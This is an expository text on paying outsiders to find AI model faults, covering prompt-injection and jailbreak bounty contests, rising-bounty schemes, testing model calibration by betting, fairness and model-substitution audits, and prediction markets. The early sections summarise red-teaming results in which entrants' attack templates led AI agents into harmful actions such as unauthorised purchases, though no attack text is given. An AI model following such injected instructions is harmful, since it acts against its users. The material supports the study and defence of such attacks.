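| Entrants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | about $2.80 | about $4.60 |
| Prize money per entrant | about $86 | about $86 |

Many of the successes had the same underlying cause, so a few dollars per success is less of a bargain than it looks. In the second contest, one template, with only small changes, produced 63 successful attacks across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine of the models. Each of the four templates that worked in the most scenarios came from one person. A developer learns much less from 63 versions of one attack than from 63 different attacks, but a prize based on the number of successes is the same for both.

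Some successes were also partly luck. Language models can respond differently to the same input, and entrants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, many failed even against the model they had originally beaten. An entrant whose attack works once in 20 tries can repeat it until it works, then submit only the successful try. A sponsor could discourage this by running each attack a fixed number of times and scaling the payment to how often it succeeds.

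Paying the same for every success also steers entrants towards the weakest models. In the second contest, 8.5% of attempts succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But successes against the stronger model were more informative. In the rerun, attacks that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models, while none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B worked against Opus 4.5. The organisers hid the models' names to make it harder for entrants to pick easy targets, but they could also have paid more for attacks on models that rarely failed.

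These success rates don't measure how often the agents would fail in ordinary use. Entrants saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which harmful action they had to cause, while real attackers usually know less. Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Gray Swan has repeated the prompt injection contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty on indirect prompt injection that the AI company Reflection is sponsoring with other leading developers. Entrants in the bounty attack agents running in the same software that customers use, so what they find should be more relevant to real deployments than findings from simulated workplaces.

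Developers have also offered prizes themselves. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration of a new safeguard and challenged people to get past it on eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Four people passed all eight, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. The average prize per winner was thousands of times the average per success in the Gray Swan contests, but each winner had to defeat the safeguard on every level, and such a failure could do far more harm than one unauthorised purchase.

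### First finders and rankings

When several people find the same fault, the sponsor has to decide whom to pay. Suppose ten teams examine the fraud model, all ten find the Portuguese fault, and one also finds a rarer fault. At $100 per report, the sponsor pays $1,100, including $1,000 for a single piece of information. If only the first team to find each fault earns the $100, the sponsor pays $200.

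Paying only the first finder suits rare and severe failures, where a second example adds little. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got past its model's safeguards on all ten questions in a biology and chemistry set. But in the fraud example, nine teams did useful work on the Portuguese fault, and at least eight of them would be paid nothing. Next time they may hurry to submit claims they haven't checked, or not take part.

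Some contests soften this rule. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest for programs that tell birds from bicycles, in which each week's attacks would be collected and the prize for breaking a program split among the teams that broke it, so an attacker a day slower than a rival would still earn something. *Build it, Break it, Fix it*, a presentation about a security contest for programmers, describes making a bug worth more if fewer teams find it. This encourages teams to look for deeper problems, although they can't know what a bug is worth until everyone else has finished.

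A ranked contest gives prizes to the entrants with the most or the best finds. The sponsor knows the total cost in advance, however many faults turn up. But someone who expects to finish fiftieth has little reason to report a good find, and a person with one important discovery can lose to someone with many copies of a minor one. The 2025 agent contest reduced these problems by splitting its $171,800 among several leaderboards for total successes, speed and being the first to break a model, which gave newcomers and specialists more ways to win.

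AI entrants make rankings harder to interpret. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) examines contests in which teams solve hacking puzzles for points. The organisers of one online event, RitzSec, allowed limited help from AI but afterwards banned about a hundred teams for breaking the rules on its use. According to the paper, such rules are nearly unenforceable online, where organisers can't watch contestants work. Other contests require fully automated entries, and a team's ranking may then depend heavily on how much computing power it can buy. Unclear rankings are a concern for contests meant to compare people, but a sponsor who only wants to find faults has less reason to care whether a person or a program found them, unless automated entrants drive away people who would have found different ones.

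### Falling returns and rising bounties

Bounty programmes for ordinary software tend to yield less over time. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne using data up to February 2016. Most had a burst of discoveries within weeks of launch, after which the rate fell roughly in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme receives about 40% as many reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth. Programmes varied, and Twitter's received reports at an almost constant rate.

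The decline was steeper for individual bug hunters. Later bugs paid more on average, but the chance of finding another one in the same programme fell faster than the reward rose. By the study's estimates, a hunter's expected payoff for the tenth bug in a programme was about a third of that for the first. Hunters who spread their work across many programmes did better, and many switched to new programmes when they opened. In the study's simplest statistical model, each new programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to each existing programme.

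A fall in the number of reports can therefore mean that the easy bugs are gone, that the hunters have left, or both. Maillart and colleagues recommend spending on new recruits rather than on keeping hunters who have already done well, because each person has a particular set of skills and soon runs out of bugs those skills can find. In their data, a programme with twice as many hunters received slightly more than twice as many valid reports. They also suggest drawing attention to major software updates, when there are new bugs to find. An AI developer could do the same by reopening its bounty whenever it releases a new version of a model.

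The second Gray Swan contest had no such decline. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for all 13 models, and several models began to fail more often partway through, possibly because entrants were reusing a strategy that had worked. One likely reason for the difference is that a software company normally fixes a bug and pays for it once, while the contest's models stayed the same and one attack template could succeed in many scenarios. The contest also lasted only three weeks, and most of the HackerOne decline took longer.

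When returns fall, organisers can raise the reward, but a very large bounty has side effects. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Bounty programs could swat more bugs with better tools* (2015), the bounty specialist Katie Moussouris discussed a proposal for the US government to pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for any software vulnerability. She expected it to draw researchers away from older, widely used products and towards easy bugs in new ones. She also thought developers might quit their jobs to hunt for bugs in products they had worked on.

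*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed using the size of the reward to measure how hard a product is to break. Suppose a company offers $1,000 for each new flaw, fixes every reported flaw, and eventually stops receiving reports. Finding another flaw then presumably costs more than $1,000. If someone sells the company a flaw in a competitor's product for $100, breaking that product costs no more than $100. The company can use the two prices to argue that its own product is more secure.

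Starting the reward at $1,000 would mean paying far too much for easy flaws, so Schechter suggests starting low and raising it until someone claims it. Ozment's *Bug Auctions* (2004) sets out the details. Only the first person to report a flaw earns the reward, which then drops back to its starting level. In his example, the reward starts at $100 and grows by $1 an hour, reaching $436 after 14 days without a report. Minor defects earn a fixed fraction of the current amount. An independent third party checks the reports, so the company can't avoid paying by pretending it already knew about a flaw. The third party may also charge testers a fee to discourage frivolous claims.

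Ozment points out that this is an auction with one buyer and many possible sellers. A tester who finds a flaw on the first day can wait for a higher price, but another tester may report it first and leave her with nothing. Competition therefore keeps the price close to what it would cost the next person to find the same flaw. But when nobody else is likely to find it, she can safely wait. If only one customer-service worker in Lisbon has noticed the Portuguese fault, a rising bounty gives her a reason to stay quiet for weeks while the fraud continues.

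Schechter's measurement also depends on the flaws running out, because the company has to fix each one and keep paying until the reports stop. Nothing in the Gray Swan results suggests that reports about AI agents would stop soon at any reward above a few dollars. The average payout of $2.80 per success suggests that breaking one of those agents was cheap, though it doesn't prove that the cost was below $2.80, because many entrants worked for a chance at a larger prize, for reputation or for fun.

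A rising bounty may be more useful for the fraud model, where the sponsor can ask for a certificate of sub-optimality instead of single misses and fix each group of messages that bettors identify. The reward would then measure the cost of finding another group on which the model does measurably worse than it could. By Ozment's reasoning, criminals would sell a flaw rather than exploit it only if the reward at least matched what they expected to gain from using it. If the Portuguese fault lets a gang steal $50,000 a month, a $1,000 bounty will attract honest bettors but is unlikely to tempt the gang.

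## Using one bettor's winnings as evidence against the model

Suppose a bettor picks 20 Portuguese messages that the fraud model scored at 10%, and six of them turn out to be fraudulent. The sponsor expected about two, and must decide whether the model is faulty or the bettor was lucky. The usual statistical test requires the tester to fix the sample size beforehand, which is awkward for live traffic because nobody knows in advance how large a fault is or how many messages it will take to show it. If the bettor bets on each message as it arrives and reinvests her winnings, her wealth at any moment measures the strength of the evidence.

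### From one unit to twenty

Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, set out the procedure. The bettor starts with one unit of wealth. Before each outcome, she chooses a bet that would be fair if the model's score were right, meaning that she would get back what she staked on average. The resolver announces the outcome, her wealth rises or falls, and she carries the result into the next round. She can't borrow, so her wealth never falls below zero. If a ticket costs p and pays x, her wealth after message t is

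W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t(x_t − p_t))

where λ_t is the number of tickets she buys per unit of wealth, or sells if it is negative. This running total is her wealth process. She can change λ from message to message, and set it to zero when she has no opinion.

The sponsor chooses α, the acceptable risk of a false alarm, and rejects the claim that the scores are right as soon as her wealth reaches 1/α. For a risk of 5%, she needs 20 units.

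This rule relies on Ville's inequality. If the scores are right, then

probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

Suppose 1,000 people each start with one unit, bet against a perfect model, and quit if they reach 20 units. Because the bets are fair, the group's average wealth can't typically rise above one unit, whatever they stake and whenever they stop. This means that typically no more than 50 of them can reach 20. If more did, they alone would hold over 1,000 units, and the others couldn't bring the average back down to one because nobody can hold less than zero.

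Because of the word "ever", the bettor can check her wealth after every message, stop when it reaches 20, or carry on longer than she planned, and the risk of a false alarm stays at 5%. Ordinary tests don't allow this. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps checking a p-value is certain to see a "significant" result eventually, even when nothing is wrong. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. The forecaster can't validly run the planned test early, but if she waits and the bias reverses in the second half of the year, the full-year data may look fine.

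The bettor's wealth is an e-value, which Ramdas and Wang define as a statistic that is never negative and whose average is at most one if the claim under test is true. One divided by an e-value is a valid p-value, so 20 units correspond to a p-value of 0.05. E-values from successive studies can be multiplied. For example, one bettor might stop at 5 units, and a colleague who has seen this might start again with one unit on next month's messages and reach 4. Their combined e-value is then 20. P-values are harder to combine here, because the colleague might not have run the second study if the first had gone badly.

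An ordinary test amounts to a single all-or-nothing bet that pays 1/α if the data fall in the rejection region and nothing otherwise. When the sample size is fixed in advance, this bet may detect a fault more often than a series of smaller bets. But a bettor who loses it has no money left to keep betting.

### How much to stake

In the faulty group, a dollar spent on tickets returns three dollars on average, so the bettor's average wealth would grow fastest if she staked everything on every message. She would have a 9% chance of reaching 100 units, which would happen if the first two messages were both fraudulent. Otherwise she would go broke before reaching 20 units.

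Because her wealth multiplies from round to round, she does better to maximise the average logarithm of her payoff. If she knows the true rate q, the best stake multiplies her wealth by q/p when a message is fraudulent and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) when it isn't. Here those factors are 3 and about 0.78, which she gets by spending two ninths of her wealth on tickets each time. Her average growth per message, in natural-log units called nats, is

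0.3 × ln 3 + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.154

Reaching 20 units takes ln 20 ≈ 3 nats, or roughly 20 messages from the faulty group. That group is 5% of traffic and she doesn't bet on the rest, so this takes about 390 messages in total. The six frauds in 20 messages would leave her with 3⁶ × (7/9)¹⁴ ≈ 21.6 units, just over the 20 needed to reject the model's scores. With two frauds, as the scores implied, she would have about 0.1 units.

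Shekhar and Ramdas note that this growth rate is the best available and equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, a standard measure of how far apart they are. The logarithm of her wealth is also the amount by which her probabilities have outscored the model's under the logarithmic scoring rule, a proper rule that scores each prediction by the log of the probability it gave to what happened. Large wealth is therefore similar evidence to a certificate of sub-optimality, since both show that a second set of predictions does better than the model's on messages chosen in advance.

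Evidence accumulates much faster when the bettor has better information. Suppose again that another 45% of the traffic is correctly scored at 10%. A bettor who sees only the scores then buys 10-cent tickets worth an average of 12 cents, and her wealth grows by only 0.0021 nats per bet. She needs about 2,850 messages of ordinary traffic to reach 20 units, seven times as many as a bettor who can tell which messages come from new accounts writing in Portuguese.

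### Betting without knowing the rate

The bettor in this example knew that the true rate was 30%, but real bettors have to guess. A bad guess can lose money even when it is in the right direction. Someone who believed that 60% of the Portuguese messages were fraudulent would stake more than half her wealth each time and slowly go broke, although every ticket she bought was underpriced. Shekhar and Ramdas note that Shafer's work on testing by betting offers no strategies for choosing bets beyond basic cases, such as when both the claim under test and its rival are fully specified.

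One solution is to divide the starting unit among several guesses of the fraud rate. Suppose the bettor puts a third of a unit behind each of the rates 20%, 30% and 50%. After six frauds in 20 messages, a full unit behind each guess would have grown to 12.3, 21.6 and 4.2 units, so she has the average, 12.7 units. She will probably need a few more messages to reach 20 units, but she didn't have to know the rate. *Betting against the simulator* (Bortolato, 2026) similarly averages wealth over a grid of different stakes.

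Another solution is to adjust the stake as outcomes come in. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use a rule called the online Newton step. Applied to the fraud tickets, with g = x − p as the gain on one ticket, the rule is

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + 2.22 × z_t / (1 + z₁² + … + z_t²), where z_t = g_t / (1 + λ_t g_t)

The bettor starts with a stake of λ = 0 and keeps it between −½ and ½. After each outcome, she moves it in the direction that would have made more money, by smaller amounts as the sum in the denominator grows. If the first Portuguese message is legitimate, she sells 0.22 tickets per unit of wealth on the next one. After the first fraud, she switches to buying at or near the upper limit.

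That limit is very cautious here, where the best stake is 2.2 tickets per unit of wealth. Even if she bought half a ticket per unit from the start, she would need about 40 messages from the group instead of 20. The limit suits the problem Chugg and colleagues study, where a bettor can gain or lose up to one unit on each ticket. On a 10-cent ticket she can lose only 10 cents, so she could safely use a higher limit.

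### Betting in fairness audits

Chugg and colleagues test whether a model gives two groups of people the same average prediction. In each round, the bettor receives one prediction from each group and gains or loses in proportion to the difference. If the averages differ by Δ, they prove that the expected number of rounds is at most proportional to

(1/Δ²) × ln(1/(Δ²α))

Halving the gap therefore more than quadruples the number of rounds needed. The formula is better for comparing audits than for predicting their length. With the proof's constants, a gap of 0.2 and a 5% risk give a limit of about 23,000 rounds, far more than a real audit should need.

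The experiments used three datasets. In predictions of credit-card default, the gap between people with and without a university education was 0.034. In predictions from US census data, the gap between people with and without eyesight problems was 0.09. By the formula, the credit-card gap should take at least seven times as many rounds to detect as the census gap. On health insurance data, the average predicted risk was 0.235 for men and 0.174 for women.

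Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with a standard permutation test run after every batch of data. Without a correction for repeated testing, the permutation test occasionally flagged unfairness sooner than the betting test, but its false-alarm rate was above 50%. With a correction, it was usually slower. In one version of the experiment, the model was fair for the first 400 rounds and then became unfair. The corrected permutation test often exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate in that version because it assumes that the data don't change over time, while the betting test's false-alarm guarantee still held.

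If the money for an audit runs out early, the auditor can draw a single random number U between 0 and 1 and reject the model if the bettor's wealth is at least U/α, where α is the allowed risk of a false alarm. If α is 5%, a bettor stopped at 5 units has a 25% chance of success, and the overall risk of a false alarm is still at most 5%. This is mathematically sound, but a developer might reasonably object to losing an audit because of a random draw.

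A win in such an audit is evidence of unequal treatment, which is different from exploitable error. If the developer corrected the fraud model's score for new Portuguese accounts to 30%, those accounts would have higher scores than other accounts, so a bettor testing for equal average scores could still win, but one buying tickets on fraud could not. To look for exploitable error, the auditor has to bet on outcomes, as Arnold and colleagues do with weather forecasts. If a forecast of tomorrow's temperature is calibrated, the actual temperature should fall below the forecast's 10th percentile on 10% of days, below its 20th on 20%, and so on. A bettor can stake money on the ranges she thinks come up too often. In simulations, these bets detected faults about as well as existing tests that require a fixed sample size.

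The length of an audit also depends on what the auditor can see. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) audited models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The audit allowed a gap of up to 5 percentage points between the shares of men and women predicted to earn more than that. To reject a model with a 17-point gap, the auditor needed an average of 191 queries when it saw only the model's decisions, and 77 when it saw the logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. For a model with a 9-point gap, the averages were 2,349 and 708.

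When audits used only decisions, detecting the smaller gap took about 12 times as many queries. Chugg and colleagues' formula, with the permitted 5 points subtracted from each gap, predicts about 11 times, which is close given that the tests and data are different. Audits of gaps near the 5-point limit often ended without a verdict. When Pitsiorlas and colleagues compared only people who actually earned more than $50,000, one model had a gap of 7.5 points, and 16 of its 20 decision-only audits were inconclusive. The savings from using logits also call for some caution, because that audit measures a gap in logits instead of decisions. Pitsiorlas and colleagues use likelihood-ratio thresholds instead of a wealth process, and they don't claim an exact limit on false alarms.

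### Betting on language models

Zhou and colleagues use a required accuracy to price bets on a language model's written answers. In one test, a system for reading clinical notes had to be right at least 83% of the time in every group that made up 5% or more of cases, so a ticket that paid a dollar when an answer was wrong cost 17 cents. An automated auditor chooses which answers people should mark, learns from the results, and bets on groups where it predicts more errors.

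The system extracted information such as housing problems and drug use from 81 notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditor didn't know which category an answer belonged to, yet it learned to pick the inaccurate ones more often. The most successful betting strategy split the starting wealth among bets that began at different times, so that losses while the auditor was still learning didn't use up all its money. In another test, a model's answers to chemistry questions contained a planted fault, and a bettor who already knew where the fault was could prove it with 15 to 25 marked answers.

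Betting can also show whether a company is serving the model it advertises or secretly sending some queries to a cheaper one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses prompts that ask for random output. Each language model fails to be random in its own way, so the replies help to identify the model. The betting test needed an average of about 28 queries to detect that 30% of replies came from a smaller model in the same family, and about 68 when they came from an unrelated model. It raised false alarms on 0.45% of honest services, compared with 2.35% for a classical sequential test, although both were allowed a rate of 5%. But it almost never detected a change in the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are. *SLICE* (2026) uses two of the same prompts with another betting test. Its replies came from real models, but the researchers simulated the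 switching between them, so the test has not yet detected switching by a real company.

Bortolato's method works when the auditor can generate outputs from the advertised model but can't calculate their probabilities. The auditor generates M outputs from that model, mixes in the one the service returned, and scores each on how likely it is to have come from the service. The payoff is M + 1 times the service output's share of the total score. If the service runs the advertised model, every output is equally likely to be the service's, so the average payoff is exactly one whatever scoring method the auditor uses. In an audit of a language-model service, choosing each prompt based on earlier replies cut the number of queries by up to 61%. The auditor must generate the comparison outputs under the same conditions as the service's output. Otherwise the bettor's wealth can grow exponentially even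 when the service is running the advertised model.

A bettor's wealth can measure a model's accuracy as well as test it. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, run a separate bettor against every possible value of a model's average score on a benchmark. The values whose bettors' wealth hasn't reached 1/α form a range that narrows as the model answers more questions, and the tester can stop when it is narrow enough. They also tried using older models' results to choose the most informative questions, but picking at random often worked about as well. One reason is that a question the tester rarely picks must be given a large weight when it comes up, so the bettor must stake less to avoid going broke.

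The same weighting appears in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026), where the main expense is paying people to label answers. The tester starts with a prediction of every label, pays for a few real labels, and bets on the corrected average. Dividing each correction by how often the tester picks that type of prompt lets them concentrate on prompts where they expect poor predictions without biasing the result.

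### When many people bet

Ville's inequality limits the risk of a false alarm for each bettor separately. If 1,000 people with no edge bet against a model, up to 50 of them on average may turn one unit into 20 by luck. A sponsor who treated each of these wins as proof of a fault could try to repair 50 faults that don't exist. Retesting the 50 winners with a fresh unit each and new messages would rule out most of them, but two or three might reach 20 again.

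The sponsor can correct for this by averaging everyone's wealth. Arnold and colleagues note that an average of e-values is also an e-value, even if the bettors copy one another. With 1,000 bettors, the sponsor rejects the model's scores when they hold 20,000 units between them. If only one bettor has found the Portuguese fault and the others have lost nearly everything, she has to reach 20,000 alone, which takes about 64 messages from the group instead of 20. If 100 bettors have found it, each needs only 200 units, or about 35 messages. The sponsor can't multiply the bettors' wealth, because they bet on the same messages and multiplying would count the same evidence many times.

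Alternatively, the sponsor can raise the threshold for each bettor. Chugg and colleagues do this when they audit several groups by running J games at once and rejecting when the wealth in any game reaches J/α. For 1,000 bettors the threshold is again 20,000 units, so a lone bettor with a real edge needs the same 64 messages. This threshold is 1,000 times higher than for a single bettor, but she needs only about three times as many messages because her wealth grows exponentially.

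Averaging is never slower, since the average reaches 20 as soon as any one bettor has 20,000. But it shows only that the scores are wrong somewhere, while the higher threshold also identifies a bettor whose claim the sponsor can act on. The e-BH procedure is less strict than the higher threshold and still identifies individual bettors. The sponsor ranks the bettors by wealth and accepts the top k if each of them has at least J/(kα). Ten bettors out of 1,000 would need 2,000 units each, which would take about 50 messages from the faulty group. Some of the accepted claims may be false, but their expected share is at most α. Bortolato used e-BH in a trial of five insulin-dosing strategies to identify the one for which a patient simulator was wrong.

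All these corrections must count everyone who started betting, including those who went broke and left. They also apply to a single bettor who tries many theories. A bettor who tests 1,000 different groups of messages, each with a fresh unit, has the same chance of a lucky win as 1,000 bettors testing one group each.

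## Running a market among many bettors

A sponsor with many bettors usually wants one corrected score for each message, which it can't get from a list of their winnings. One bettor may know about new Portuguese accounts, another about suspicious links, and a third may be wrong about both. If the sponsor sells them all tickets at the model's fixed price of 10 cents, it also pays every bettor who finds the same error. A market solves both problems because the price moves with each trade.

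### Paying for a better forecast

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting what she believes. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, call a rule strictly proper if every other report earns her less on average. A rule that paid her one dollar times the probability she had given to whatever happened would not be proper, because she could expect to earn more by lying. If she believed that a message had a 30% chance of being fraud, she would expect 58 cents for reporting 30% and 70 cents for reporting 0%.

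The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. It pays b × ln(r), plus any constant the sponsor chooses, where r is the probability the bettor gave to the outcome that occurred and b sets the size of the payments. The quadratic rule, which is based on squared error, is also strictly proper.

A scoring rule works well for one forecaster, but ten forecasters may give ten different numbers, and the sponsor still has to combine them. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes a way round this, the market scoring rule. The market keeps a single current forecast, here starting with the target model's score, that anyone may change. A trader who changes it receives the score of her new forecast and pays the score of the one she replaced. With the logarithmic rule, she therefore gets

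b × ln(new probability / old probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred.

Take b = $100 and a message from the faulty Portuguese group. A trader moves the forecast from 10% to 30%. If the message is fraud, she earns 100 × ln(30/10) = $109.86. If it isn't, the probability of what happened has fallen from 90% to 70%, so she loses $25.13. At the true rate of 30%, she gains $15.37 on average. For a true rate q and an opening price p, a trader who moves the price to q gains on average

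b × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The part in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same 0.154 nats by which a lone bettor's wealth grew on each of these messages.

| Change in forecast | If fraud | If not fraud | Average at a true rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | +$109.86 | −$25.13 | +$15.37 |
| 10% to 20% | +$69.31 | −$11.78 | +$12.55 |
| 20% to 30% | +$40.55 | −$13.35 | +$2.82 |
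| 10% to 50% | +$160.94 | −$58.78 | +$7.14 |
| 50% to 30% | −$51.08 | +$33.65 | +$8.23 |

Two traders who each make half of the correction share the same $15.37, but the first gets most of it. Someone who overshoots to 50% still makes money on average, and leaves $8.23 for whoever moves the price back to the true rate. Because the second half of the correction earns little, the market may stop short of the true rate. If checking the evidence takes $5 worth of a trader's time, she won't do it to move the price from 20% to 30%.

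The same trade can also be treated as buying tickets. Moving the price from 10% to 30% means buying about 135 one-dollar tickets for $25.13. The first ticket costs 10 cents, the last costs 30 cents, and the average is just under 19 cents. An automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell, can quote these prices.

### Thin markets and the cost of subsidy

Ordinary betting markets can work well without a subsidy when enough people trade. Hanson cites an experiment at Hewlett-Packard in which internal markets predicted printer sales better than the official forecasts in six of eight cases, even though the official forecasters had seen the market prices. But these markets need someone on the other side of each trade. If one customer-service worker in Lisbon knows about the Portuguese fault, and everyone else knows that they know nothing about it, nobody has a reason to sell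 tickets to her. Hanson calls this the thin market problem.

Without a subsidy, it is also unclear why anyone should trade, since one trader's gain is another's loss. A rational trader should wonder what the person offering the bet knows. People trade anyway, but a sponsor can't count on this for every obscure question about a fraud model. A market scoring rule avoids both problems because the sponsor is willing to lose money to anyone who improves the forecast, so the worker in Lisbon can trade even if no one else does.

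Each trader pays off the previous one, so the intermediate scores cancel and the sponsor owes only b × ln(final price/opening price), however many traders moved the price. With b = $100 and an opening price of 10%, the most the sponsor can lose is 100 × ln(1/0.1) = $230.26, which happens when traders become certain of fraud and are right. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that a sponsor minimises its expected bill by opening the market at its own beliefs. If the model's 10% were right, the sponsor would expect to pay at most $32.51 per message, which is b times the entropy of the opening forecast.

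Trading has to close before anyone can know the outcome, as with payments for single misses. If the true rate is 30%, a trader who had already seen the bank's complaint would collect about $76 on average by moving the price all the way to the right answer, but only $15 of that would be payment for finding the model's error.

The subsidy also adds up across messages. Correcting the 500 faulty scores in every 10,000 messages at b = $100 costs an average of about $7,700. Setting b to $1.30 would reduce this to $100, about what a bettor could make by buying one 10-cent ticket on each message. But traders would then earn an average of only 20 cents per corrected score. That might be worthwhile for someone using a program, but it wouldn't be for someone reading messages one by one.

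A small b also makes the price easier to move. At b = $100, a trader has to risk $25.13 to move the price from 10% to 30%. At b = $10, the same $25.13 moves it from 10% to about 93%. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a LessWrong post, argues that b should reflect how important the question is, and that a sponsor might lower it once key information becomes public. The post also objects that the sponsor pays for information that everyone can then use. A developer that repairs its model gets much of the benefit itself, but in fraud detection, scammers could use a public price to check which messages the market rates as safe.

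*Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes one such market, DAGGRE, which covered foreign events and was funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. From September 2011 to May 2013 it covered about 100 claims at a time and had about 300 users a month. The organisers paid users $3,000 a month in total, about $10 each, regardless of how well they forecast. DAGGRE therefore shows that a few hundred people can keep such a market going cheaply, but it gives little evidence about the effect of the subsidy in the formula.

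### Betting on changes to the model

Running a separate market on every message is wasteful when the fault affects a whole group of messages. The sponsor can instead let traders make conditional bets. It opens a single market on a message that it will draw at random, and a trader changes the market's probability of fraud for the case where the message is in Portuguese and comes from a new account. If the drawn message is from that group, she gains $109.86 or loses $25.13 as before; otherwise she neither gains nor loses money.

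Hanson proves that, with three or more possible outcomes, only the logarithmic rule ensures that a conditional bet leaves the probability of its condition unchanged. For example, a bet on fraud among Portuguese messages doesn't change the market's estimate of how many messages are in Portuguese, so a trader can correct the part she understands without disturbing the rest. In the worst case, covering every combination of features costs the sponsor no more than running separate markets on each feature. However, updating all the combined prices can take impractically long when there are many features.

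A more direct alternative is to let people bet on the model itself. Abernethy and Frongillo proposed this in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems* (2011) as an improvement on the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million to the first team to predict film ratings 10% more accurately than a baseline. A 9.9% improvement would have earned nothing, and a 20% improvement would have earned no more than a 10% improvement. Teams also had a strong incentive to keep their methods secret from one another.

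In their mechanism, the sponsor publishes the current model, and anyone can replace it with a modified version by placing a bet. The next person modifies that version. When betting closes, the sponsor reveals the test data, and each participant's profit is

loss of the model before her change − loss of the model after it

where the sponsor chooses how to measure loss. A participant whose change makes the model worse on the test data pays for the damage.

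For the fraud model, the sponsor might measure the average squared error on 10,000 hidden messages and pay $50,000 per unit reduction. Suppose a trader raises the score for new accounts writing in Portuguese from 10% to 30%. She gains $1.60 for each fraudulent message in that group and loses 40 cents for each legitimate one. If the group has 150 fraudulent messages and 350 legitimate ones, she earns $100, which is the dollar value of her certificate of sub-optimality. Anyone who finds the same fault later gains nothing. Because nobody sees any test results until betting ends, traders can't tune their changes to the test data.

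The sponsor has to make sure that losers pay. Abernethy and Frongillo require each participant to deposit enough to cover her largest possible loss, which here is about $200 and would occur if all 500 messages were legitimate. People may hesitate to deposit that much, so the sponsor could give vouchers to the first participants. But someone betting with a voucher has nothing of her own to lose, which makes wild guesses more attractive.

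The payments always add up to the total improvement between the first model and the last, so the sponsor can choose what share of the benefit to give away. Abernethy and Frongillo work this out for a firm that pays a dollar for every bit it needs to store a stream of data, and uses forecasts of the data to compress it. If it pays traders α dollars for each bit their forecasts save, its expected cost per character is

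H + (1 − α) × D(final) + α × D(first)

Here H is the cost that would remain even with a perfect forecast, and D measures how far each forecast is from the truth. At α = 1, the final forecast drops out of the formula, and the firm gives the traders the whole benefit of any improvement. At α = 0.5, the firm keeps half of the benefit, and if the traders make the forecast worse, their losses cover half of the damage.

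*Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that the contest, in which traders bet by changing a whole model, is strategically identical to a prediction market with a matching scoring rule. A trader in either may therefore have the same reasons to withhold what she knows until later. In practice, though, a ticket holder can sell before the outcome, while someone who bet on a change to the model may not be able to undo it after others have changed the model again.

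### How budgets select good bettors

A market scoring rule gives anyone with enough money the power to set the price. A market can also give more influence to bettors who have been right before, if it makes them live on their winnings. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analyse a market in which every bettor maximises the average growth of her wealth, as the lone bettor did in betting against the fraud model. There is no subsidy, and an auctioneer sets the price so that purchases and sales match. They prove that

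price = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each bettor believes probability p and holds share w of the total wealth.

Suppose the sponsor gives the target model an account with 90% of the money, and a program bets for it as if its scores were right. The other 10% belongs to a bettor who believes that 30% of the Portuguese messages are fraudulent. The opening price for those messages is 12%. If the first is fraud, money moves from the model's account to the bettor's, raising her share to 25% and the price of the next message to 15%. After six frauds in 20 messages, she holds 71% and the price is 24%. Both sides' estimates stay the same throughout, and the price changes only because money moves between them. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that these transfers exactly follow Bayes' law, with each bettor's share of the money treated as the probability that she is right.

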